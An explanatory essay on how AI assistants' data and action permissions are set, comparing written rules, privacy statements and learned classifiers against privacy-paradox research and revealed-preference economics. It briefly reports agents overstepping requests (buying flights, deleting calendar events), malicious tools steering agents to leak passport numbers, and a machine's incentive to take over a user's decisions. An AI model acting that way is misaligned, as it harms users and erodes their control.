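# Stated and revealed preferences in AI assistant permissions: written rules compared with learned models

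## What is a permission policy, and when is it faithful to the user?

A permission policy determines which of a person's data an AI assistant may read, whom it may share that data with, and which actions it may take on the person's behalf. The policy can be a list of rules, a page of settings, a few sentences of guidance, or a statistical model that predicts what the person would answer. Operating systems and phone apps have long had permission policies, but permissions are harder to set for assistants built on large language models, because these assistants choose their own steps and often need many pieces of data for a single errand. Users can write the policy themselves, or a model can learn it from the details of each request and the user's earlier choices. Researchers disagree about which approach comes closer to the user's wishes, partly because of the privacy paradox, the reported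 gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behaviour.

A traveller might ask an assistant to book a flight from Seattle to Salt Lake City. The assistant could read her calendar to find a free day, a scan of her passport to fill in her details, and her card number to pay. It needs the calendar and the card, but it may not need her passport number for a domestic flight, even though the booking form may have a field for it.

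### Agents and permission requests

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use "AI agent" to mean a system that combines a large language model with ordinary software so that it can call external tools. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, list the usual parts: the language model, a system prompt that defines the agent's function, a memory that holds the user's data and past interactions, and the tools. When the traveller asks for a flight, such an agent picks a travel tool, works out what information the tool needs, makes a plan and carries it out. It may take the dates from her message and her date of birth from memory, and ask her only for her card details.

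A permission request is a single instance of the assistant seeking to read data, share it or take an action. Each request involves the data or action, a recipient and a task. For example, the assistant may seek to send the passport number to the booking site to buy the Salt Lake City ticket. It may also seek to read the June calendar to find a free day, in which case the assistant itself is the recipient.

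An agent's requests can go beyond the user's wishes even without an attacker. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), which describes an access control system for agents, notes that an agent told to find a good flight might buy one, and an agent told to find room in a calendar might delete existing events. Tools add a further risk. Wu and colleagues point out that a malicious or buggy travel tool can direct the agent to include passport numbers in domestic bookings.

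### Why phone-style permissions fit agents badly

Phones have used two permission models that AI assistants could copy. Up to version 5.1, Android, Google's phone operating system, had users grant higher-risk permissions when they installed or updated an app. Since version 6.0, apps have had to ask for these permissions, such as reading the calendar, while they run. Android still grants low-risk permissions, such as setting the wallpaper, automatically at installation.

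Installation is too early to set an agent's permissions. Install-time permissions require the developer to know what the software will need, but an agent's needs depend on the task and on what its tools return. When the traveller sets up her assistant, nobody knows whether she will fly to Utah or Japan, or which site she will book through. If she had to set permissions then, she would have to grant everything or forgo the service.

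Run-time prompts suit a phone app because the app uses few resources, usually just after the user does something that explains the request. Under Android's guidance, developers should ask as late as possible. For example, a messaging app should request the microphone only once the user has pressed the button that sends an audio message. An agent, however, may need several pieces of data in quick succession while the user is busy elsewhere. Prompting for each one defeats the purpose of delegating and leads to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention after answering many prompts.

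Some users switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and file systems, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the same weakness across products, whose typical approval prompt is a single-line raw command.

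With one tap, a user can also turn an answer about a particular case into a fairly broad standing rule. The Gemini agent in Android Studio, Google's programming environment, offers "Allow" for a single task and "Always allow" for repeated ones. According to Android's *Manage agent permissions*, a high-level grant, such as permission to write files, automatically covers all related sub-tools.

### Ways to set a policy

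Formal rules are the most exact option. In Sharma and Grossman's system, a permission pairs a resource with an action on it. The pair `Year(2026)::Month(June), read` lets the agent see the traveller's June calendar. Before each call to an outside service, the software checks that the user has granted all the permissions the call needs, and blocks it otherwise. With the June permission alone, the agent cannot look at July or add an event on 29 June. It needs separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the card.

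Such rules give the same result every time, but they can only express distinctions that somebody has built in. "Pay if the ticket costs less than $200" is awkward to express, because the designers would have to treat a checkout under $200 as a separate resource. Sharma and Grossman also don't say which permissions a user should grant, and their software enforces the traveller's rules even if they don't suit her.

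Rules can be non-technical. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for consequences such as spending money or accessing private information. "Allow" and "never" decide requests in advance, while "ask" sends each request back to the user at run time.

A privacy statement is a looser form of written policy, a short plain-language description of the user's sharing preferences. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) gave language models such statements as guidance. A statement may contain a general attitude (the user worries about privacy), a rule of thumb (she allows access when the benefit is immediate) or a concrete rule (she shares location only for navigation). The model reads the statement together with the details of the request,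 fills any gaps the statement leaves, and allows or refuses the request.

The user can also write no rules and answer permission prompts as they come. Each answer settles one request, and a model can learn from the history of answers.

A context classifier estimates the probability *p* that the user would allow a given request, based on the details of the request and sometimes on her past choices. The system allows the request when *p* is at least a threshold *t*. Suppose the classifier gives 0.95 for reading the June calendar and 0.60 for sending the passport number. The system would allow both requests at *t* = 0.5, but only the calendar request at *t* = 0.9. A higher threshold means fewer wrongful grants (access that the user would have refused) but more wrongful refusals (access that she would have allowed). A designer can also set a middle band of probabilities in which the system asks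 the user. The model's coverage is the share of requests it decides without asking her.

Real systems mix these methods. Michael and Roesner, who surveyed 21 proposals, separate three stages: the user specifies a policy, the system derives an internal policy from that input, and the system enforces the result. For example, the traveller could type "let it see my calendar for June", a language model could translate the sentence into a formal permission for her to check, and conventional software could enforce it. The same kind of software could also enforce a classifier's predictions, so the dispute between written and learned policies is mostly about where the decision comes from.

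Michael and Roesner use a passport example to show why a single policy for everyone fails. Suppose a company allows passport data to reach only the websites of recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct a customer who books through a specialist travel service, while still allowing airlines to receive the passport data of a customer who never wants it shared.

### Contextual integrity

Much of the research on these systems takes its idea of an appropriate request from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2004) set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, in response to public surveillance. It holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness keeps her privacy, even though she has shared sensitive information.

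Five parameters describe a flow of information. For the passport number they might be:

- sender: the traveller, through her assistant
- recipient: the airline
- subject: the traveller
- type of information: a passport number
- condition of transmission (the "transmission principle"): in confidence, and only to issue an international ticket

Changing any one of these parameters creates a different flow, and *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) concludes that one must then ask again whether the flow is justified. If the recipient is an advertiser instead of the airline, or the passport belongs to a companion whose scan is in the same folder, the earlier verdict no longer applies. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that an analysis that omits a parameter is inconclusive. For example, "May the assistant share my passport number?"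 has no definite answer until someone names the recipient and the condition. Any written rule or survey question that mentions only a type of data has the same weakness.

The theory judges a flow by the norms of a social setting. A permission policy is supposed to follow one person's wishes, which can differ from those norms, so the theory does not define a faithful policy. The traveller may be willing to break a norm by sending her companion's passport to a discount site. She may also refuse to give an airline her date of birth, although the norm allows it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise work on language models that uses the theory only to protect "sensitive" types of data or to enforce consent. In the full theory, a flow that breaks a norm can still be found legitimate after an assessment of the interests and values it affects. The theory also does not directly cover actions such as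 buying the ticket, which an assistant's policy must govern too.

The idea of a setting is also harder to apply to agents. One booking can draw on a work calendar, an identity document and a bank card, each with its own norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the relevant contexts may be hard to identify in advance, and reports disagreement over whether the theory needs to be revised or only applied differently. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) argues that security systems must adapt to contexts beyond those that people can encode by hand. This supports judging each request as it arrives, but it supports any particular classifier less strongly, since a classifier's training data may not cover the new context either.

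### Five kinds of evidence about what a user wants

A policy is faithful to the user when it allows the requests she would want it to allow and refuses the rest. To check this, a researcher needs evidence of what the user wants. There are five kinds of evidence, and the traveller could supply all five without any two agreeing.

| Evidence | The traveller's case | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude | She says that she is careful with her documents | Stated preference |
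| Written rule | She writes "never send my passport to a booking site" | Stated preference |
| Answer to a described case | In a survey, she would let a booking site have the number for a flight to Tokyo | Stated preference |
| Real choice | She taps "Allow" when the site asks for it for Salt Lake City | Revealed preference |
| Judgement on later review | Next day she learns that the flight did not need it, and says she should have refused | Endorsed preference, if the review is informed and unhurried |

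Her rule was too broad for the Tokyo trip, which she had not thought of when she wrote it. Her tap on "Allow" is useful evidence because it had real consequences, but she may only have wanted to dismiss the prompt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. They advise designers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended it to do.

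Groschupp and colleagues collected all five kinds of material for phone apps. Their 307 participants wrote privacy statements, which could include both attitudes and rules, and gave 14,682 answers about apps requesting access to data such as contacts or location. Of these participants, 184 also reported the permission settings on their own phones. Those settings are an incomplete record of users' choices because Android does not distinguish a permission the user has refused from one that no app ever requested, so the researchers could collect the grants but not the refusals.

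In the later review, participants rated 1,298 decisions that a language model had made on their behalf. They gave a single verdict on each decision and the model's justification for it, so a persuasive justification may have swayed some of them. Such a verdict is closer to an endorsed preference than a quick tap is, but it still isn't quite one. Groschupp and colleagues consider the ideal set of decisions unobtainable and instead compare their models with several imperfect references.

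The terms used in this research can make survey answers sound like real behavior. Wu and colleagues presented 205 people with vignettes about a futuristic personal assistant and asked whether it should share given items of data. They call the answers "permission decisions" and write of participants' "data sharing behavior". Groschupp and colleagues likewise call their 14,682 answers "access control decisions". No answer in either study released any of the participant's own data. The answers are stated preferences about described cases, and a model that predicts them well has learned what people say they would choose. It may or may not predict what the traveller does when a real site asks for her passport.

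### Measuring the errors

Suppose the assistant makes 100 requests over a year, and we somehow know what the traveller wants in each case. The counts below are invented.

| | She would allow | She would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy allows | 60 | 9 (wrongful grants) | 69 |
| Policy refuses | 10 (wrongful refusals) | 21 | 31 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Four measures follow from these counts. The last column applies them to a policy that allows every request without looking at it.

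| Measure | Calculation | This policy | Always allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all requests | 81/100 = 81% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Precision | correct grants ÷ all grants | 60/69 = 87% | 70/100 = 70% |
| Wrongful grant rate | wrongful grants ÷ requests she would refuse | 9/30 = 30% | 30/30 = 100% |
| Wrongful refusal rate | wrongful refusals ÷ requests she would allow | 10/70 = 14% | 0/70 = 0% |

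An accuracy figure means little without comparing it to the score of a policy that approves every request. In this example, the accuracy is 81%, but approving everything would score 70%. If the traveller had wanted 90 of the 100 requests to go through, approving everything would have scored 90%.

The problem arises with real data too. Wu and colleagues tested their model on 7,563 answers, of which 5,244 were in favour of sharing and 2,319 against, so allowing everything would score 69.3%. Their model scored 85.1% when it had each user's full history of earlier answers, but only 66.9% when it had none, which is worse than allowing everything. The model without any history was still safer, because it wrongly granted 30.6% of the requests that participants had refused, while allowing everything would have granted all of them.

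Participants in the study by Groschupp and colleagues refused 56% of requests, so a policy that always refuses scores 56% and one that always allows scores 44%. The trivial policy to beat is therefore always refusing, whereas in the study by Wu and colleagues it is always allowing. The same accuracy would be a better result in the Groschupp study than in the Wu study.

Error rates also need careful comparison, because researchers divide by different totals. Wu and colleagues report wrongful grants as a share of the requests that participants refused, which is 15.2% for the model with full history. Groschupp and colleagues report wrongful grants ("security violations") and wrongful refusals ("functionality violations") as shares of all decisions. Their wrongful-grant rate for GPT-4o with the user's privacy statement is 10.4% of all decisions, or about 19% of the requests that participants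 refused.

Over-permissioning is access that the task does not need, whatever the user thinks of it. Access to the passport number for Salt Lake City is over-permissioning even though the traveller tapped "Allow". The same grant counts as correct if the table's columns are based on her tap, but as wrongful if they are based on her judgement the next day.

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. If the assistant wrongly declines to read the calendar, the traveller loses a minute and can overrule it, but she cannot take back her card number once the assistant has sent it to the wrong site.

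## How far does what people say about privacy differ from what they do?

In experiments, people tend to disclose more than they said they would and to give up data they call important for small rewards. But studies that compare many people with one another find that those who worry more about privacy do share slightly less. A permission policy needs to account for both the size of the gap between what people say and what they do, which affects how much it matters, and its cause, which affects how to treat it.

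### Experiments that find a gap

*The Perfect Storm* (Williams, Nurse and Creese, 2018) describes one of the best-known tests, which Norberg, Horne and Horne ran in 2007. They asked participants which data they would be willing to disclose, and twelve weeks later had market researchers request the same data. Participants disclosed far more than they had said they would for every type of information, including identifying and financial details.

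Both measurements concern the same items, so the gap can't come from comparing a vague worry with a concrete choice. But the first question was about a possible disclosure, while the second came from someone who wanted the data immediately.

Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, report a larger experiment, first circulated in 2017, that was part of the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Offering some students a small incentive, pizza, for their friends' email addresses sharply reduced the share who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also varied the order in which they listed the wallets. Students often chose a wallet that was easy to pick from the list, even when it clashed with their stated privacy preferences. Giving them more information about the trade-offs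 did not bring their choices closer to those preferences.

In the pizza study, students got the pizza, but their friends lost privacy. Trading a friend's address for pizza may therefore show little regard for other people's privacy rather than for one's own. A user who lets an assistant read her contacts would be in the same position, since she would get the benefit and her contacts would lose the privacy.

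*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reviews several studies in which people's behavior did not match their stated concern about privacy. In one, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, but almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, even when the data might become public. In others, researchers observed participants in simulated online shops, and those who had said they were worried about privacy disclosed as much as those who had said they were not.

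### The gift-card experiment

All these experiments compare what people say with what they choose, as if their choices were fixed. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested whether those choices are stable.

Research assistants approached women entering two clothing shops in a mall near Pittsburgh and offered them a gift card for completing a short survey about spending. The survey was a decoy, and the experiment began when each of the 349 participants came out of the shop and collected her card. One card held $10 and was anonymous, and the other held $12 but let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. The assistants avoided words such as "privacy" and "tracked".

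Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other. The rest chose between the two, with one or the other described first. Swapping took almost no effort because both bins of cards were within arm's reach.

A shopper with settled preferences should take the anonymous card whenever she values an anonymous $10 card more than an identified $12 card, regardless of which card she started with. The researchers assigned shoppers to groups at random, so about the same share of each group should have ended up with the anonymous card, but the shares differed widely.

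| How the shopper met the choice | Ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Started with the anonymous card | 37 of 71 (52.1%) |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 35 of 83 (42.2%) |
| Free choice, identified card described first | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |
| Started with the identified card | 6 of 62 (9.7%) |

About half of the shoppers who started with anonymity turned down $2 for their purchase data, but only a tenth of those who started without it gave up $2 to get it. A researcher who tested only the first group would report that half of shoppers value this data at $2 or more, and one who tested only the second would report a tenth. Acquisti and colleagues point out that the two figures can't both reflect true preferences.

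The effect of the starting card is far too large to be due to chance, but the effect of the order of description is less certain (*p* = 0.056). The stakes were also low and the setting narrow: $2, one mall, only women, and data that went only to researchers. But other studies find similar gaps with larger sums. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* (Nielsen, 2021) cites a survey of American adults in which the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but demand $80 a month to give access to it.

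### What the correlations show

Experiments like these compare averages, but other researchers have tested whether the people who worry most about privacy also share the least. Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar (2017), in *Online privacy concerns and privacy management*, pooled 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. Worried people were less likely to use online services and to share information, and more likely to take protective measures. Concern did not predict whether people used social networks, a result consistent with the paradox. For most outcomes, concern was linked about as strongly to behaviour as to intentions; the exception was information sharing, the outcome most at issue in the paradox.

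A later meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues (2020) concluded the opposite, that the paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun (2021) reran the analysis in *Does the privacy paradox exist?* and rejected that conclusion. Yu and colleagues had compared a statistical model that included a direct path from concern to disclosure with one that didn't, and had reported that the model with the path fitted badly. That model includes every possible path, so it necessarily fits the data perfectly, and the reported figure was an error.

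The comparison also left out the indirect effect of concern, which changes what people intend to do and, through that, what they do. The plain correlation between concern and disclosure captures both the direct and indirect effects. In Yu and colleagues' own data it was −0.063 (95% confidence interval −0.120 to −0.005). The corresponding figure from Baruh and colleagues is −0.13 (−0.18 to −0.07).

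Dienlin and Sun proposed treating any correlation between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter. The data of Baruh and colleagues count against the privacy paradox by that standard, while those of Yu and colleagues are inconclusive. Dienlin discloses that most of his studies have also found evidence against the paradox. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, which covers 305 papers, still describes findings on the consequences of privacy concern as inconsistent.

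A correlation of −0.13 is small. Its square is 0.017, so differences in concern account for less than 2% of the differences in sharing. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, a person from the more worried half of the population has a 54% chance of being in the half that shares less, against 50% for somebody picked at random. With Yu and colleagues' figure, the chance is 52%. The −0.13 correlation also implies that about 46% of the less worried half share less than the median, so many people who express little concern are fairly guarded in practice.

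Such a correlation rules out the strong claim that words and behaviour are unrelated, but it cannot measure how far people depart from their own statements, because it only reflects how people differ from one another. If three people say they would disclose two, four and six items, and then disclose five, seven and nine respectively, the correlation is perfect even though each disclosed three more items than they said they would. Norberg's result and the meta-analyses are therefore compatible.

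People may act on their privacy concerns even when studies find only a weak correlation between concern and behaviour. A worried person may use the same apps as everyone else but post more carefully, and a questionnaire that counts apps would miss this. Imprecise measures generally pull a correlation towards zero. Dienlin and Sun add that the studies behind Yu and colleagues' estimate typically rely on self-reports collected at a single time. Much of the "behaviour" in this literature is therefore what people say they do, and the figures do not establish that concern causes anyone to share less.

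### Why the gap might arise

The two most common explanations for this gap are that people care less about privacy than they claim and that they do not know what they are giving away. *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (Svirsky, 2018) uses an online experiment to show the limits of both. Other researchers point to the difference between attitudes and decisions, the way choices are presented, or a feeling that resistance is useless.

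#### People care little

People who care little about privacy should be willing to give it up for little money, and should not bother to protect it even when doing so is free. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch came close to testing the second prediction in 2012. According to Williams and colleagues, participants bought from one of two online shops, one of which required more personal data. Almost everyone chose that shop when it was €1 cheaper. When prices were equal, participants split evenly between the two, although they could have protected some data by choosing the other shop at no extra cost.

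The shoppers may not have been thinking about the difference in privacy, rather than being indifferent to it. Acquisti and colleagues mention an experiment by Tsai and others in which people paid a moderate premium to buy from shops with better privacy protection when the privacy information was prominent, but no premium when it was not. Indifference is even harder to reconcile with the gift card result, in which half of the shoppers who started with an anonymous card gave up $2 to keep it.

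Nielsen found a different sign that prices understate concern. She asked American adults how much an imaginary website owner should charge for his users' data. Of the 295 people in her analysis, more than 40% refused to name a price and said that the sale should not take place. Those who named a price typically asked for about ten times the market rate or more. These answers are also stated preferences, because the sale was imaginary and the data belonged to others. Still, they suggest that a small payment for data does not measure what many people mean when they say that privacy matters.

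#### General attitudes and specific decisions

Daniel Solove, a legal scholar, denies that there is a paradox. According to Cofone, Solove argues in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that researchers have confused general attitudes with decisions about particular cases. A person can value privacy highly and still decide that a certain shop may have her address. If Solove is right, general concern should predict behaviour only weakly, as it does, and answers about the particular case should predict it much better.

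There is good evidence that how much people value privacy depends on the specific information involved, and a survey question about "privacy" in general averages over these differences. In one study that Cofone cites, people valued offline data, such as their date of birth, about three times as much as online data, such as their browsing history. In another, people asked for more money to reveal their weight or age when they thought the figure was unflattering.

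Two experiments are evidence against this explanation. Norberg and her co-authors asked about the same items that the market researchers later requested, and the gap remained. In the gift-card experiment, the type of data, the recipient and the use were identical for every shopper, yet the share choosing anonymity ranged from 10% to 52%. A question about the particular case would also have to describe the default.

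#### Uncertainty about what happens to the data

Cofone's explanation is that people cannot know what will happen to their data, a condition he calls structural uncertainty, and that their choices are reasonable given what they do know. A competing view is that people plan to protect themselves, then give in to the temptation of an immediate reward and regret it.

Both accounts need an explanation for why people change their minds as a choice gets closer. Uncertainty can cause this without any weakness of will. In an invented example, someone promises you money, and the yearly chance that the promise fails is either 5% or 50%, which you think are equally likely. The chance that the promise holds through the first year is the average of 95% and 50%, or 72.5%. If it holds, the lower risk becomes more plausible, and the chance that it holds through the second year rises to about 79%.

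Waiting through the first year is therefore riskier than waiting through the second, so your choice reverses with time even though your values stay the same. You would take $100 now over $130 in a year, because $130 × 0.725 is about $94. But you would take $130 in two years over $100 in one, because the second year of waiting reduces the $130 only to about $103.

In privacy decisions, the later event is usually a harm, such as a breach, and the immediate burden is reading a policy or changing a setting. Cofone argues that people give little weight to a vague and distant harm. This argument is less rigorous than the mathematics, since an unknown danger could just as easily make people more careful.

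To distinguish between the two accounts, Cofone ran an experiment with 357 people in the United States. Each chose between a $7 Starbucks voucher, which required letting a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, and a $5 voucher with no publication. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website. All vouchers arrived on the same later date. People who fear temptation should pay to lock in the private voucher early, while people who lack information should pay to keep their options open. Cofone therefore took $1 off either voucher for waiting in one group, and for deciding at once in another.

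| Group | Private voucher at once | Publication voucher at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 30 (25.2%) | 63 (52.9%) | 26 (21.8%) |
| Waiting costs $1 (118) | 24 (20.3%) | 77 (65.3%) | 17 (14.4%) |
| Deciding at once costs $1 (120) | 12 (10.0%) | 35 (29.2%) | 73 (60.8%) |

Cofone compares the 14.4% who paid to wait with the 10% who paid to lock in privacy. That difference could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, and he acknowledges that the numbers are small. He relies more on the differences between groups. Charging people to decide at once raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging them to wait lowered it by only 7, which was not statistically significant. He concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty therefore explains their choices better than temptation does.

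The table allows a simpler explanation. In both groups with a charge, most people took whichever timing paid more. The share who waited could not fall far, because only 22% waited when it was free. Regardless of which voucher they took, 47 of 120 people (39%) gave up $1 to decide at once, compared with the 14.4% who gave up $1 to wait. Most of those 47 chose publication, so they were not guarding against temptation, and they weren't waiting for information either. They may just have wanted to finish, a motive Cofone mentions for the group without a charge.

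The experiment gives little support to the temptation explanation and only modest support to the uncertainty explanation. It also used a deliberately harmless disclosure. A survey Cofone cites supports his premise better, with 67% of American adults saying they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data.

However, people sometimes choose to remain uninformed. Nielsen describes an experiment in which people sold their personal information more readily when they could avoid seeing the privacy policy attached to the sale. The policies were short, and reading one would have taken almost no effort. Athey and colleagues found that more information did not change students' behaviour. Both findings suggest that uncertainty is not the whole explanation. If it were, people should welcome information and act on it.

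#### Defaults and framing

On this view, people often have no precise preference to reveal, so their choices depend on how the options are presented. If so, changing only the preset option should change what people choose. The gift card study is the best evidence for this view, and two newer experiments extend the result to data that companies collect.

*Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* reports that people valued their own Facebook data 22% less when sharing was the default than when they had to opt in, and 37% less when the suggested prices ran from $0 to $50 than when they ran from $50 to $100. *Designing Consent* reports a field experiment on cookie banners, the notices in which websites ask to track visitors. When the banner treated the options equally, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Placing an option behind extra clicks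 made them much more likely to choose one that was easier to reach. Many closed the banner without choosing, so the default applied.

Framing explains differences between groups better than differences between individuals. Of the 71 shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 37 kept it and 34 swapped it. All 71 were given the choice in the same way, so the split must come from differences among the shoppers themselves.

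#### Resignation

People may also value privacy but no longer believe they can protect it. Nielsen describes a sense of defeat among users of digital services, and thinks it is justified because companies have routinely ignored "do not track" requests and broken their own privacy policies. People who feel this way would share freely where refusing seems pointless, but protect themselves where protection plainly works. This fits the finding that privacy concern doesn't predict social network use, if people see those networks as hard to avoid.

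Resignation does not easily explain the gift-card result. The anonymous card offered effective protection, and switching to it cost $2 and took a few seconds, but 56 of the 62 shoppers who started with the identified card declined it. Resignation also fits poorly with the meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues, in which people who worried more about privacy generally took more protective measures. People may be resigned about particular services more than about privacy as a whole.

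No single explanation covers all the evidence. Framing has the strongest experimental support, since people's choices changed when researchers randomly varied how the options were presented. Solove's distinction best accounts for the weak correlations. The two explanations are compatible because a person can have real and specific preferences that are not firm enough to withstand a change of default.

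### Predicting one person's choice

Suppose an assistant has to predict whether the traveller will let a booking site have her passport number. Her remark that she is careful with her documents helps little. If general concern predicts behaviour here as it does in the meta-analyses, her remark changes the estimated probability by only a few percentage points from what one would guess for anyone.

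Answers to described cases, like those that Wu and colleagues and Groschupp and colleagues collected, should do better because each case specifies the data, the recipient and the task. Norberg's result suggests that people may refuse more often in such answers than they would if they received a real request. If so, a model that reproduced the answers perfectly would refuse some requests that users would approve.

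Past choices reflect real rewards and real inconvenience, but they also reflect the default. Of the shoppers who started with the identified card, 90% kept it, so most of their choices could be predicted without knowing anything about them. Only 52% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it. A model trained only on the first group would look accurate but would fail when the starting card changed. The same could happen to an assistant that learned from prompts with "Allow" preselected and then had to predict answers to prompts without it.

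Timing can matter too. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 15-second delay between a privacy notice and the decision led people to act less privately. A useful record of the traveller's choices would therefore include her answer, what the prompt looked like, which option was preset and what she was doing at the time.

Shoppers were randomly assigned a starting card, so the 42-point difference between the two groups implies that at least about 42% of shoppers would have ended up with a different card if they had started with the other one. Even a complete description of those shoppers and their attitudes could not have predicted their choices without information about which card they started with.

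People are more consistent when they compare one disclosure with another than when they trade disclosures for money. Nielsen describes a laboratory experiment in which participants had their body fat and IQ measured, then chose which result to reveal and to how many people. The choices of 63% formed a consistent order, but when the trade-offs involved money, 53% were inconsistent. A model may therefore learn more from the traveller's choice between sharing her passport number with an airline and sharing her calendar with a hotel than from the discount she would accept for either.

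## When words and choices differ, can a person's considered wishes be recovered?

Nobody can work out a person's considered wishes from a record of choices alone, because very different wishes can produce the same choices. Anyone who infers wishes from choices has to make an assumption about when people make mistakes. Economists have long disagreed about what to assume, and a designer who trains a permission model on users' past answers adopts one of the disputed assumptions, often without meaning to.

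### Choices as the standard

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the theory of revealed preference in papers published in 1938 and 1948. He wanted to describe what shoppers buy without guessing what they think. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded bundle B, she has revealed a preference for A over B. To be consistent, she must then never buy B when she could also afford A. If her choices pass a stronger version of this test, which covers chains of choices (A over B, then B over C), an economist can construct a ranking that explains everything she buys.

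A permission request lets a person either share the data and get the benefit or refuse and go without. On Samuelson's theory, the traveller who taps "Allow" prefers sharing. Training a model to reproduce her taps applies the same theory. The theory is appealing because taps have real consequences and nobody has to judge whether her reasons were good.

The consistency test depends on what counts as the same choice. Shoppers in the gift-card experiment chose differently depending on the card they started with. An economist could count their choices as consistent by treating "keep the anonymous card" and "switch to the anonymous card" as different options. But that ranking wouldn't help decide which card to hand out first, just as a log of taps doesn't help decide which button to preselect.

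People also choose things they don't want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write that revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation, but that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

Some people reject the terms of the choice. In Nielsen's experiment on pricing website users' data, more than 85% of the participants who could look up the market price did so, and 40% of those who looked still refused to name a price. Ignorance of the market price does not explain their refusal. A theory that infers a value from every trade cannot infer one when people think the trade should not happen.

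### Considered judgement as the standard

Another position relies on a person's endorsed preference, which is what she would want after thinking the case over with the relevant facts. The economics paper *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, which would make a person's actions rational, from normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. It names five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times.

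Their evidence comes from savings and investment, but a permission prompt can meet all five conditions. The prompt may have a default answer and show a command that the user can't read. The user may never have suffered a leak, and the website that wants her data may have designed the request. The convenience is immediate, while any harm comes later.

Beshears and colleagues still rely on behaviour, but they give more weight to some kinds, such as the choices people make when there is no default and they must decide actively, and the choices they settle on after long experience. They also use what people report about their own preferences.

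However, a judgement on review may be no more settled than a tap. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of a puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research showing that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. A person may therefore have several considered judgements, depending on who conducts the review, what they tell her and when. A designer who aims at endorsed preferences has to specify these details of the review as well as the question it asks.

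### Discarding choices made in error

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge a person's welfare by her choices, but not by all of them. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation, such as the default or the time of day, that may change the choice but should not matter to an outside evaluator. In their definition, option *x* is better for a person than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

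If the traveller refuses to send her passport number to an advertiser however the prompt is designed, refusing is better for her by the definition. If she agrees to send it to a booking site only when "Allow" is the default, the definition does not rank allowing against refusing.

An evaluator can fill some of these gaps by discarding choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before stepping into the road, which nobody would take as evidence that they wanted to be hit. Similarly, a user might tap a prompt that she had no time to read. The evidence has to concern how the person made the choice, since otherwise an evaluator could call any choice he disliked a mistake.

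In practice, careless choices are hard to tell from considered ones. An approval within half a second may be careless, or it may come from someone who has seen the same calendar request fifty times and knows what it does. An evaluator who discards few choices leaves many options unranked, but if he discards many, the result depends mostly on his own view of what counts as an error.

### The charge of paternalism

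Suppose the traveller taps "Allow" and the assistant withholds her passport number anyway, because it predicts that she would regret sharing it. She could fairly complain that the assistant had taken the decision away from her. Defenders of this approach usually reply that the standard is her own judgement, not the designer's. They can add that copying her taps is not neutral either, because it lets her habits and whoever designed the prompt influence the outcome.

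This reply works only if the prediction of her judgement is right, and the surest way to check is to ask her. It also leaves open who should decide when she and the system disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann show why this second problem is serious. They measure how well a person is doing by her regret, which is the gap between the outcome she gets and the best she could have got by her own standards. An imperfectly rational person has some regret, so a machine that only minimises regret has an incentive to take control of her decisions. They acknowledge that their mathematics does not yet capture self-determination. Aiming to satisfy users' considered wishes does not ensure that they stay in charge, so a designer who wants that must add it as a separate requirement.

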